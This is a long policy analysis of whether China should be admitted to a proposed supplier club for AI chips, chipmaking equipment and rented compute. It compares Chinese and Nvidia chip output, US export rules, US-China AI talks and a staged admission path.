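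Sharing information with a rival is less risky than giving it a veto. The club could let the rival attend technical meetings and see early drafts of new entries and notices of refused sales. The notices would help a rival that wants to stop the same buyers, but they could also lead a less scrupulous one to new customers or reveal what the other members' intelligence services know. The club could start with notices about buyers that everyone distrusts and share more if the rival also refused to sell to them.

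The other members could also promise not to discriminate against the rival. CSIS reports that Russia stays in Wassenaar partly to "ensure that the WA is not directed against it". But Wassenaar's founding text already contains that promise, and it did not prevent members from restricting exports to Russia under their own laws. The promise would do little for the rival unless it also limited national controls. The United States would almost certainly refuse such limits, since it relies on its national controls to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

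A narrower option is to let each member veto only the controls that name it. This reverses the CSCE's 1992 rule, which denied a veto only to the state concerned. Under this option, a rival could block a decision to refuse it certain goods, but not the addition of a sensor to the control list or a control aimed at a third country. The club's controls against third countries, where the rival's exports matter most, would remain as strict.

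Control lists name goods, not buyers, so an entry for quantum computers can be aimed at China without mentioning it. China would probably ask for a veto over any control aimed at it in practice, and someone would have to decide which proposals qualified. If the members decided by a two-thirds vote, as in the Council of Europe, the allies would control the decision, but if China decided, it would have a full veto again. Limiting the veto to controls that name a member would avoid this dispute, but the clubs hardly ever adopt such controls, so a rival would probably want access to technology as well.

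## What China's membership would add to a compute club and what it would cost

A compute club would be a supplier club for advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, and remote access to the chips through data centres. No such club exists. The United States has its own rules on all three, its allies have copied some of them, and China is the main target. Inviting China to help write the club's rules would be a reversal like the one in 1996, when Russia, a former target of CoCom, became a founding member of Wassenaar.

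Whether China belongs in the club depends on what the members want the club to do. If they want to stay ahead of China in AI, admitting it would defeat the purpose. If they want to keep dangerous AI from other states and armed groups, China would add little today, because it exports few chips, but could add a lot later. If they want every major developer, themselves included, to accept the same safety limits, they can hardly do that without China.

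### China's share of AI chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while the American company Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. In H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022, Huawei's output will be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much compute. Both companies have competitors at home, so these are not national totals, but China's share of world output is probably only a few per cent.

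Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply a processor with data fast enough to keep it busy. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, could produce tens of millions of processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity on them. But only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 will contain high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and half of the total use a slower kind of memory.

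Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its compute output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. In an optimistic scenario where China expands its production of this memory 18-fold by 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, which is still less than Nvidia makes now.

The same gap appears in data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia can supply to its computers, and Huawei's sales to infer which chips it probably contains. They estimate its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only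 two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

China has plenty of buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts its data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States, though much of this does ordinary computing. The Chinese developer Z.ai has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a full gigawatt would need about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's output for the year.

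China is in a much stronger position on critical minerals, which chipmakers need and whose export it controls. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that letting Nvidia sell its H20 chips in China again was part of a deal over rare earths. A compute club that admitted China would have a say over these minerals only if it put them on its control list, which China could veto.

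### Keeping a lead over China

Current American policy aims to keep China behind. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real target of the chip controls is advanced AI, which needs a lot of compute. Training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 25,000 AI processors, and a leading model in 2030 might take millions. A country that makes few chips and cannot import many would find it hard to keep up.

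Until recently, a Chinese company could get round the controls by renting chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this in its November 2026 rule. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. A data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence, and one that already serves such a customer must get a licence within 90 days. Officials decide case by case. They exempt the systems that shops and social media use to recommend products and posts.

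The rule also covers countries from which chips might be diverted. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain reporting requirements. The Bureau says it may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter export controls. It also says it wants to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. China would have had to agree to all this if it had belonged to a club that decided by consensus.

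Several proposals would extend the effort to allies. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally its partners to deny China the equipment that matters to China's military ambitions. The proposed MATCH Act in the US Congress takes the same approach to chipmaking equipment. Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on the AI supply chain, has a wider membership. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined it within 48 hours of each other in January. Qatar makes no advanced chips, so Pax Silica looks more like a coalition built around American technology than a supplier club with a control list.

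Admitting China makes no sense for this purpose, because China would add no coverage and could veto controls on itself. The members could also satisfy China by selling it the chips, but they would give up the lead they wanted to protect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

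### Does exclusion create a competitor?

Critics reply, with good evidence, that the controls give China a reason to build its own supply, which the allies will not control. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) attributes Huawei's large role in China's $50 billion AI chip market directly to the American restrictions. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), from the business site Huxiu, reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, believes the company now has a larger share of that market than Nvidia, although he gave no figures. Nvidia told investors in August that its difficulties in China were helping competitors win customers and developers.

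In the long run, which chips developers use may matter more than one year's sales. Most AI software runs best on Nvidia's chips because engineers have spent years adapting it to them. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek has since published tools that let programmers use the same code on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. The longer Chinese engineers work with Huawei's hardware, the easier that hardware will be to sell abroad.

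But the Chinese government would probably want its own chip industry even without the controls. It has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national grid of data centres with 80 per cent domestic chips (James, 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*). It has also discouraged purchases that Washington allows. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that the United States requires Chinese buyers to use their H200 chips only inside China, while Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, so a company that obeyed both governments could use the chips hardly anywhere.

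The effort has not brought Huawei close to Nvidia either. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up, because the controls limit the techniques it most needs.

China is building its own supply because it cannot rely on buying chips, and a seat in a club would not change that. If the members admitted China but still refused to sell it their best hardware, Huawei would have the same customers and government support as before. The competing supply is therefore a reason to relax the controls, but only a weak reason to offer China a vote.

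### Keeping chips from other states and armed groups

A club could instead try to keep large amounts of compute from governments and groups that might use AI to develop weapons or attack computer networks. China might share this aim, at least for groups that threaten it too. Its membership would then add coverage only to the extent that China would otherwise supply those buyers.

China exports almost no AI chips at present. Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reports that the company has shelved its global rollout and that Huawei's Xu said in September it could not make enough AI equipment for customers in China. This may not last. The same month, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) mentioned Malaysia and Egypt as markets that Huawei was exploring. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei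 sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will launch two more AI chips in 2027.

The coverage-times-depth model shows how much this would matter. Suppose that only the allies and China sell advanced chips to third countries. Suppose also that a club of the allies alone would have a depth of 0.90, and that admitting China would lower it to 0.80 because China would block some new controls. The shares below are illustrative.

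| China's share of chips available to third countries | China outside | China inside, controlling all its exports | China inside, controlling half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent, roughly as now | 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.89 | 1.00 × 0.80 = 0.80 | 0.995 × 0.80 = 0.80 |
| 10 per cent | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 | 1.00 × 0.80 = 0.80 | 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 |
| 30 per cent | 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 | 1.00 × 0.80 = 0.80 | 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 |

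Today the allies do better without China. If China controlled all its exports, admitting it would become worthwhile once its share passed about 11 per cent. If it controlled only half of them, the threshold would be 20 per cent. If China were more obstructive and pulled depth down to 0.60, its share would have to be at least a third for admission to be worthwhile, even with perfect enforcement.

China's enforcement of the rules would be in serious doubt. *A Marriage of Convenience?* (Maggard, 2026) describes how Russian companies turn to Chinese ones for dual-use goods that Russia's arms industry needs in wartime. It also finds that Beijing seems to limit cooperation on advanced weapons when such cooperation does not serve China's own ambitions, which suggests that the government can restrain its companies when it wants to. China's nuclear exports followed a similar pattern, in that it adopted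 the NSG's rules but kept supplying Pakistan, its best customer.

The table may understate the value of admitting China now, because it counts shares of supply, and a small buyer needs only one willing seller. Training GPT-4 took 25,000 processors, less than 2 per cent of the number Huawei makes in a year. China could therefore supply a foreign government with a cluster of that size while exporting very few chips by the standards of the world market. But a model trained on that cluster would be several years out of date. If leading models come to need millions of chips, China will not be able to spare enough for a customer to compete at the frontier, unless its production grows much faster than Epoch AI expects.

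A group with less money wouldn't need to train a model, because it could download and run one of the strong open-weight models that Chinese developers have released. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 among the latest. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so China's decisions about which models to publish probably matter more for armed groups than its chip exports do. A compute club would have no say over those decisions.

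China could also supply foreign customers without exporting any chips, by renting them capacity in Chinese data centres. A club worried about third countries would have to control such rentals too, much as the United States now does with China's access to foreign data centres. China might accept a rule against renting compute to terrorists, but it would look carefully at any wording that other members could use against Chinese companies.

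This aim is in some tension with keeping ahead of China. As long as the controls hold Chinese production below domestic demand, China has few chips to sell abroad, and the club hardly needs it as a member. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that if the United States loosened the controls, China could build AI data centres around the world that compete with American ones. The allies would then have a better reason to want China under common export rules, but China would have less need for anything they could offer.

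### Common limits for every major developer

Existing supplier clubs restrict their members' exports but not their domestic activities. A compute club meant to make AI safer would also have to limit its members' own AI development. Members might agree, for example, to cap the compute used to train a model, or to allow larger training runs only after inspectors had approved the safeguards.

Such limits would be hard to make work without China. American developers would object to stopping at a cap that Chinese developers could exceed, and the US government would probably agree with them. The limits would also fail to achieve their purpose, because a dangerous model is no safer when a non-member trains it.

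Some designs try to solve this by starting with allies. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States tried to use its lead in nuclear technology to promote peaceful uses and reduce the dangers. O'Keefe wants the United States and its democratic allies to do something similar with AI. In an interview with Lawfare, he argued that the few countries that control the chip supply chain could form the core of a global system and set rules for how others use the compute. He hoped the system would also benefit "anyone who wishes to join them".

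*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a stricter version. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI (the most capable models). The United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs in a joint project. Access to chips would be the main incentive to take part.

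These plans have a practical advantage over a universal agreement, because the allies can begin without waiting for China. They could write strict rules while every member wants them, and China would have to accept those rules to join. China also has a strong incentive to join at the moment, because Huawei makes so little compute that Chinese developers would benefit greatly from legal access to Nvidia's chips.

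But a government cannot offer China chips for joining a safety agreement while also withholding them to stay ahead. An allied club would have to choose between these aims. If it chose to keep its lead, it could offer China only membership under rules that China did not write. Chips will also become a weaker incentive as China produces more of its own, so waiting would make it harder to draw China into a safety agreement, though it would not hurt the club's other possible aims in this way.

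Supporters of an allied club could answer that China is too far behind for its absence to matter yet. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the 14-fold difference between Colossus 2 and Horinger equals a little over two years of growth. If the allies stopped expanding their largest training runs, they might have about that long before a single Chinese site caught up, or longer if Huawei's memory shortage continues. They could have less time if Chinese developers linked several sites or found ways to train with less compute. Limits among the allies could therefore be useful temporarily, but they would come under pressure once a Chinese model approached them.

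Other researchers have proposed that the United States and China jointly stop training the most capable systems. Such an agreement would eliminate the United States' lead, slow down useful applications and require inspections that could reveal secrets, but its supporters think uncontrolled competition would be worse. People who believe that more powerful AI could escape human control see little value in being ahead in building it, while those who think the main danger is an authoritarian government with the best AI will think the agreement favors China.

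Rivalry alone does not rule out common limits. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union competed for nuclear superiority and reactor sales while signing arms control agreements that benefited both. But those agreements were separate from the supplier clubs, and the Soviet Union's participation in the early Nuclear Suppliers Group did not limit its own arsenal.

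China's membership would also make compliance easier to check. Without it, the other members would have to keep estimating the capacity of Chinese data centres by counting cooling towers. Cottier and Bye give a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger, one of the best-studied data centres in China, so an outsider can't distinguish a site that respects a limit from one with almost four times as many chips. Members could report how many chips they make and where they install them, and inspectors could compare the two figures.

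A veto would still be a problem, though a smaller one than in Wassenaar. If developers learn to get more from the same compute, members would have to lower the cap to keep its effect, and either China or the United States could refuse. Members could avoid such a veto by agreeing in advance on a series of automatic reductions, as the Montreal Protocol did with its early cuts to ozone-depleting substances. Scheduling changes to a cap on training compute would be easier than scheduling changes to a control list, because the cap is a single number.

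### What a seat would reveal and delay

Whatever the club's purpose, membership would give China early warning of new controls. At Wassenaar, about nine months pass between a proposal and the plenary's decision, and a buyer could use that time to stockpile. Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, even without a seat in any club that was discussing those controls. They accumulated more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips, by Epoch AI's estimate.

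Much of the technical information is already public, since governments publish their control lists and analysts publish detailed studies of China's bottlenecks. Drafts of new controls and notices of refused sales are more sensitive. A draft reveals which gap the allies have noticed, and a useful draft on chipmaking equipment would almost inevitably reveal to Chinese engineers which tools the allies consider hardest to replace.

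Delay would do more harm in this field than in most. The United States restricted advanced chips and equipment in October 2022, extended the controls to older lithography machines a year later, added memory in December 2024 and dealt with remote access in November 2026. China would have had reason to veto each of these steps. Even without a veto, a new technology can take three years to go from a Wassenaar proposal into national law. At the current rate, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 36-fold in that time.

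The allies could bypass a Chinese veto with parallel controls, as they did with Russia's, and would lose little coverage because they make nearly all advanced AI chips. China's veto would therefore do less harm, but for the same reason the allies don't need China in the club to control most of the supply.

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* warns that a club of like-minded states may encourage a parallel market in which outsiders such as China and Russia trade under their own guidelines. But it finds that political differences and commercial competition often outweigh the benefits of a broader club. It proposes that like-minded suppliers coordinate more closely with each other while keeping the existing clubs, where they can still negotiate with rivals.

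Governments could divide compute controls in the same way. The allies could keep the controls on chipmaking equipment to themselves, since their hold is strongest there and China's membership would add least. China could belong to a separate body that counted chips, monitored large training runs and, if China's exports grew, agreed on which third-country buyers to refuse. China would have a veto in that body but not over the equipment controls. It would also know that the other members were meeting separately to decide what to withhold from it.

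## Whether China and the United States could agree to share a compute club

Beijing and Washington would both have to consent to a body in which China helped to count chips and vet third-country buyers while the allies alone decided their equipment controls. Neither government seems to have proposed one. In September 2026 they opened official talks on AI and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, but in November the United States tightened its chip controls again and China threatened to retaliate. A shared club is therefore not achievable for now, though the two governments could take smaller steps towards one without giving anybody a vote.

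### China as critic and user of export controls

In international forums, China objects to export controls, but it also uses such controls heavily. SIPRI reports that the UN resolutions China has sponsored since 2021 complain of "undue restrictions" on access to technology for peaceful purposes. China's 2022 statements about the resolutions left open the possibility of alternatives to the supplier clubs. The 2024 resolution was milder and asked states only to draw up guiding principles. In a white paper on arms control from late 2025, China repeated the complaint but also stressed its active part in the NSG.

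China has built a control system that resembles the American one. It can bar named foreign companies from receiving Chinese dual-use goods, and it keeps a watch list of companies that do not cooperate with checks on how they use those goods. It put more than 50 companies and other bodies on a separate "unreliable entity" list in 2025, up from four in 2024. China also claims authority over goods after they leave the country, so a foreign company that re-exports Chinese dual-use items, or products containing them, has to follow Chinese law. Only the United States had claimed such authority before, and China had strongly criticised it for doing so.

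China has used several of these controls to respond to other governments' actions. In December 2024, the same month the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to American buyers. In October 2025, at the height of its tariff dispute with the Trump administration, it extended its re-export controls to cover certain critical materials. In January 2026, it banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users after Japan's prime minister commented on Taiwan. In April 2026, it listed seven European organisations, officially for selling arms to Taiwan, one day after the EU announced sanctions on Chinese companies.

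China suspended the October 2025 rules within weeks, after President Trump and President Xi met in South Korea. The suspension was for a year, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China has now extended it only until 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the ban on gallium and the other materials is suspended until 27 January. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on dual-use exports to American military users remains in force.

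China sees less of a contradiction in this than its critics do. It says its own controls protect national security and American ones abuse the same idea. Washington's view is roughly the reverse. For a compute club, it matters more whether China would control an item because the suppliers agree that it is dangerous, even when China has no quarrel with the buyer. It has done so in the NSG, at least on paper. But SIPRI notes that other governments complain that China has not adequately explained its newer controls, and that it has imposed some suddenly and withdrawn them just as quickly.

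### What the United States will and won't sell

American export controls also serve more than one purpose. SIPRI writes that under President Biden they often went beyond the clubs' lists but stayed focused on national security. The Trump administration has kept or expanded them and also used them to bargain in trade talks. That makes it harder for Chinese officials to believe that any particular control was imposed for security reasons, and encourages them to hold out for better terms.

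The United States offers China older chips but refuses to sell it the best ones. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 20 November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get a licence for. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own. If China hardly wants the H200, the United States would have to offer a better chip to draw it into a compute agreement, and so abandon the policy Bessent was defending.

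The United States announced its remote-access rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the ministry still extended the suspension of the gallium ban, but for two months instead of another year. The shorter extension probably let China avoid a clash before the two presidents meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, while leaving it able to reimpose the ban soon afterwards.

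January could be difficult because the wider trade truce expires on the 10th and a new US Congress takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), expects Democrats to press the administration for stricter controls on advanced AI chips.

### Talks on AI in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks that followed as the two countries' first on AI under the Trump administration. Officials held them alongside trade negotiations, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

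Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists two decisions on AI from the visit. The two governments set up an AI Dialogue to discuss risks and benefits, with another round due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. On 10 November Bessent said they also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

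EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that nobody has said publicly who will staff the incident channel or what should happen after a warning. As of 5 December, neither government seems to have published results from the November round of talks.

The presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this one of the main achievements of the trip but did not describe a way to verify it. The presidents left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, told reporters that the summit would not change the basic American decision to compete with China.

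The leaders also speak differently about the risks. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said in September that AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports a similar split in November. Xi may be sincere, but his position has not yet required China to give anything up. China can safely call for cooperation that the United States will refuse, much as some governments could support India's bid to join the NSG knowing that China would block it.

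Trump's opposition to global regulation may be less of an obstacle to an export agreement than to common limits on training. Limits on training would restrict American developers, whereas an export agreement would restrict foreign buyers, which his administration already does. An agreement about third-country buyers would therefore probably win support in Washington more easily than any other kind of compute club. It would still go well beyond what the two governments have accepted, since none of their AI agreements restricts what either may export.

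### The price for each side

Suppose the club had one short list covering large AI systems and the rental of equivalent capacity, and its members agreed on conditions that every buyer in a third country had to meet.

The United States could keep all its controls on China, as Wassenaar members have kept their own controls on Russia. It would have to share some information about suspicious buyers, let China block changes to the short list, and keep that list out of trade negotiations. If American officials offered even once to relax the list in return for rare earths, China would reasonably conclude that the controls had never been meant to stop dangerous buyers.

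In return, the United States would get a promise about exports that hardly exist yet. This is a poor bargain today, but China would give up little by making the promise while Huawei has no large customers abroad to protect.

The drawbacks for China would be mainly political at first. It would have to accept that a group of suppliers may restrict compute, after telling the UN for years that such groups hold back developing countries. American officials could then cite China's agreement when defending their own controls, including those on China. Asia Times (2026) reports that 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, formed AI partnerships with China in July. Some of them might reasonably object to the two largest AI powers deciding how much compute everyone else can buy.

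China would gain a say in the rules and some recognition as a responsible supplier, but its record suggests this would not be enough to persuade it to join. When China tightened its nuclear controls in the 1990s, it wanted civil nuclear trade with the United States in return. This time it would presumably ask for relief from the chip controls.

The remote-access rule might give American negotiators something smaller to offer. The United States could extend the rule's exemption for recommendation systems to other ordinary business uses if Chinese companies rented from data centres that agreed to report what their customers run. This would have some value for companies with foreign operations without giving China the chips themselves. But many in Congress would oppose even that, and officials would have to be confident that they could tell ordinary use from training an advanced model.

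### Reviewing China's old applications

In June 2026, SIPRI proposed starting with the existing clubs, whose members would review China's pending applications to the Australia Group, the MTCR and Wassenaar. SIPRI presents this as a gradual process and does not expect China to be admitted quickly.

China's admission would face vetoes in all three clubs. India belongs to all of them and could block China, as China has blocked India's entry to the NSG since 2016. Japan is also a member of all three, and China is currently refusing to supply dual-use goods to Japan's armed forces. Russia would probably welcome China into Wassenaar and the MTCR, but it has reportedly obstructed other candidates and might want something in return for its consent.

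India's position suggests an exchange in which China stops blocking India in the NSG and India accepts China in other supplier clubs. Both could join on the same day, so neither would have to trust the other to keep its word afterwards. The rules allow such an exchange, but it is unlikely. China would have to let India into the NSG without Pakistan, or persuade the group to admit both, in return for seats it has largely lost interest in, and India can already buy most of the nuclear goods it needs.

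If China joined Wassenaar, its veto would do less harm at first than later. Russia already blocks many of the controls that China would dislike, and a second objection to the same proposal has no effect. But if a future Russian government stopped obstructing the club, China could still do so, and the allies would have lost their best chance to repair the control list.

Closer involvement may also do less to rein in China's own controls than SIPRI hopes. Wassenaar could not make China give up its restrictions on critical minerals, just as it has not prevented the United States from restricting chips. Closer contact might persuade Chinese officials to explain or narrow these controls, but membership would not oblige them to.

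The Australia Group would be the best place to start a review. China's lists were already close to the group's in 2005, the field changes fairly slowly, and China has no obvious interest in letting terrorists make nerve agents. The missile club would be much harder because Chinese companies have helped supply Iran. But the Australia Group has no rival power among its members, and they may want to keep it that way.

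A review could be useful even if it did not end in admission. Members could ask China to compare its lists with theirs entry by entry and explain the differences, which SIPRI says China has not yet acknowledged in public. Australia, the group's informal secretariat, has some interest in the subject. In September its officials discussed China's controls and the future of the clubs with academics and companies at a workshop in Canberra (SIPRI, 2026). If Chinese officials would not explain their mineral controls even in a confidential review, the allies could hardly expect them to justify individual chip sales.

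### A route in four stages

A compute club would not have to give Russia or India a veto, because its founders could choose whom to invite. They could also wait to give China a vote until they had seen how it behaved. The following sequence is hypothetical.

| Stage | What governments would check | Who could block | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national rules | Whether each country requires a licence for the same systems and rentals, and enforces this against its own companies | Each government, for its own rules only | A government repeals its rule or uses it to punish a third country |
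| Warnings about smugglers and non-state buyers | Whether warnings lead to refused sales, seizures or arrests | Each government can withhold a warning | A leak, or a sale to a buyer named in a warning |
| Adherence to a narrow common list | Existing contracts, licences granted and refused, and where the largest systems went | Each government can decline to adopt an entry | A large shipment that the exporting government cannot explain |
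| A vote on that list only | The same records, and whether members use their votes in unrelated disputes | Any member, for changes to this list | The agreement expires after five years unless all members renew it |

**Parallel national rules** would require no negotiation, though talks would help. China could already publish technical thresholds for AI systems under its own law. American officials could compare these with their own, as they do with allies' controls, without offering China the licence exception. The two governments would still have to settle how to treat a server that contains parts from both countries, since each claims authority over re-exports.

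**Warnings about buyers** have a precedent in drug enforcement. Xinhua reports that Chinese and American agencies recently solved several cases together involving new synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and caught dozens of suspects. Many of these chemicals have legitimate industrial uses, so investigators have to spot orders that don't fit the customer, much as they would when looking for suspicious buyers of AI servers.

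But most of the chip smuggling that worries American officials ends in China, and China will not help stop it. The remote-access rule is partly meant to stop this smuggling, and China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The exchange would have to begin with buyers whom both governments already reject, such as groups under UN Security Council sanctions that China has supported.

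Such groups probably buy very few large AI systems, so the exchange might produce only a handful of warnings a year. It would give officials some practice and help them find out whom to call, but they would learn little about whether China would refuse a sale it wanted to make.

**Adherence to a common list** would be a better test if the list set a general condition of supply. For example, the members could agree not to sell or rent more than a certain amount of compute to any third-country buyer unless the buyer disclosed where the chips were and let the supplier check. The condition would apply to a Chinese sale to Pakistan and to an American sale to a Gulf state. Both China and the United States would have to give up some orders from friendly governments.

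Before China adheres, the other governments should exchange written inventories of existing contracts with it, to avoid another dispute like the one over Chashma. China would also have to publish figures on licences, or at least share them with the other governments. It probably wouldn't adhere for long to a list that Washington had written alone, so Chinese experts would need to help draft the list, even without a vote.

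A vote would give China control only over changes to this list. The equipment controls would stay with the allies, and each member could still refuse any sale under its own law. An expiry date would prevent a member that abused its vote from keeping it by blocking its own expulsion. It would also let China end the whole arrangement by declining to renew, but the other members could then keep using the same list among themselves.

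The whole process would probably take most of a decade if governments wanted a year or two of evidence at each stage. That is slow compared with AI development, but perhaps not compared with growth in Chinese chip exports, which may remain small for several years. The larger risk is that an unrelated dispute interrupts the process. Within two years, China has linked minerals to tariffs, chips and Taiwan, and the United States has traded chips for minerals. Either country could suspend the exchange of warnings over a trade dispute, even if the exchange was working well.

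### Negotiating from outside

The allies could instead form their own compute club and negotiate with China as an outside party. They would write the control list themselves and offer China particular agreements. For example, China could promise not to supply certain buyers in return for wider access to rented chips. Each agreement could have its own inspections and end date, and China would have no vote on anything else.

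This is close to what the United States does now, except that it mostly negotiates alone. European and Japanese companies also depend on Chinese minerals, so their countries bear some of the consequences. China can reward one government and punish another. By late 2025 it had begun to give some exporters general licences for rare earths, and SIPRI mentions reports that it was applying its controls selectively. Allies that bargained as a club would be harder to divide, but they would first have to agree on how far to restrict China, and Washington and the EU still disagree about that.

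Separate agreements are also easy to undo. The mineral truce is now extended two months at a time, which makes it hard for companies to plan. Much of it also seems to depend on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." A club with regular meetings and permanent staff would be more stable, and officials who worked together for years might settle small disputes before they reached a president.

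On the other hand, the dependence on two leaders is a good reason to avoid a permanent commitment. Trump's successor may want much stricter controls, and China's aims may change too. If a separate agreement fails, the allies lose only that agreement, but if they give China a permanent seat too early, they may be unable to remove it for as long as Wassenaar's members have been unable to remove Russia.

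Negotiating with China while it stays outside the club is the better choice for now, and it does not rule out admitting China in stages. An allied club could adopt parallel rules with China, exchange warnings with it, and even let it adhere to a common list without making it a member. The two approaches differ only once China asks for a vote in the club, and by then the allies should know whether it has ever refused a large sale to a friendly country.
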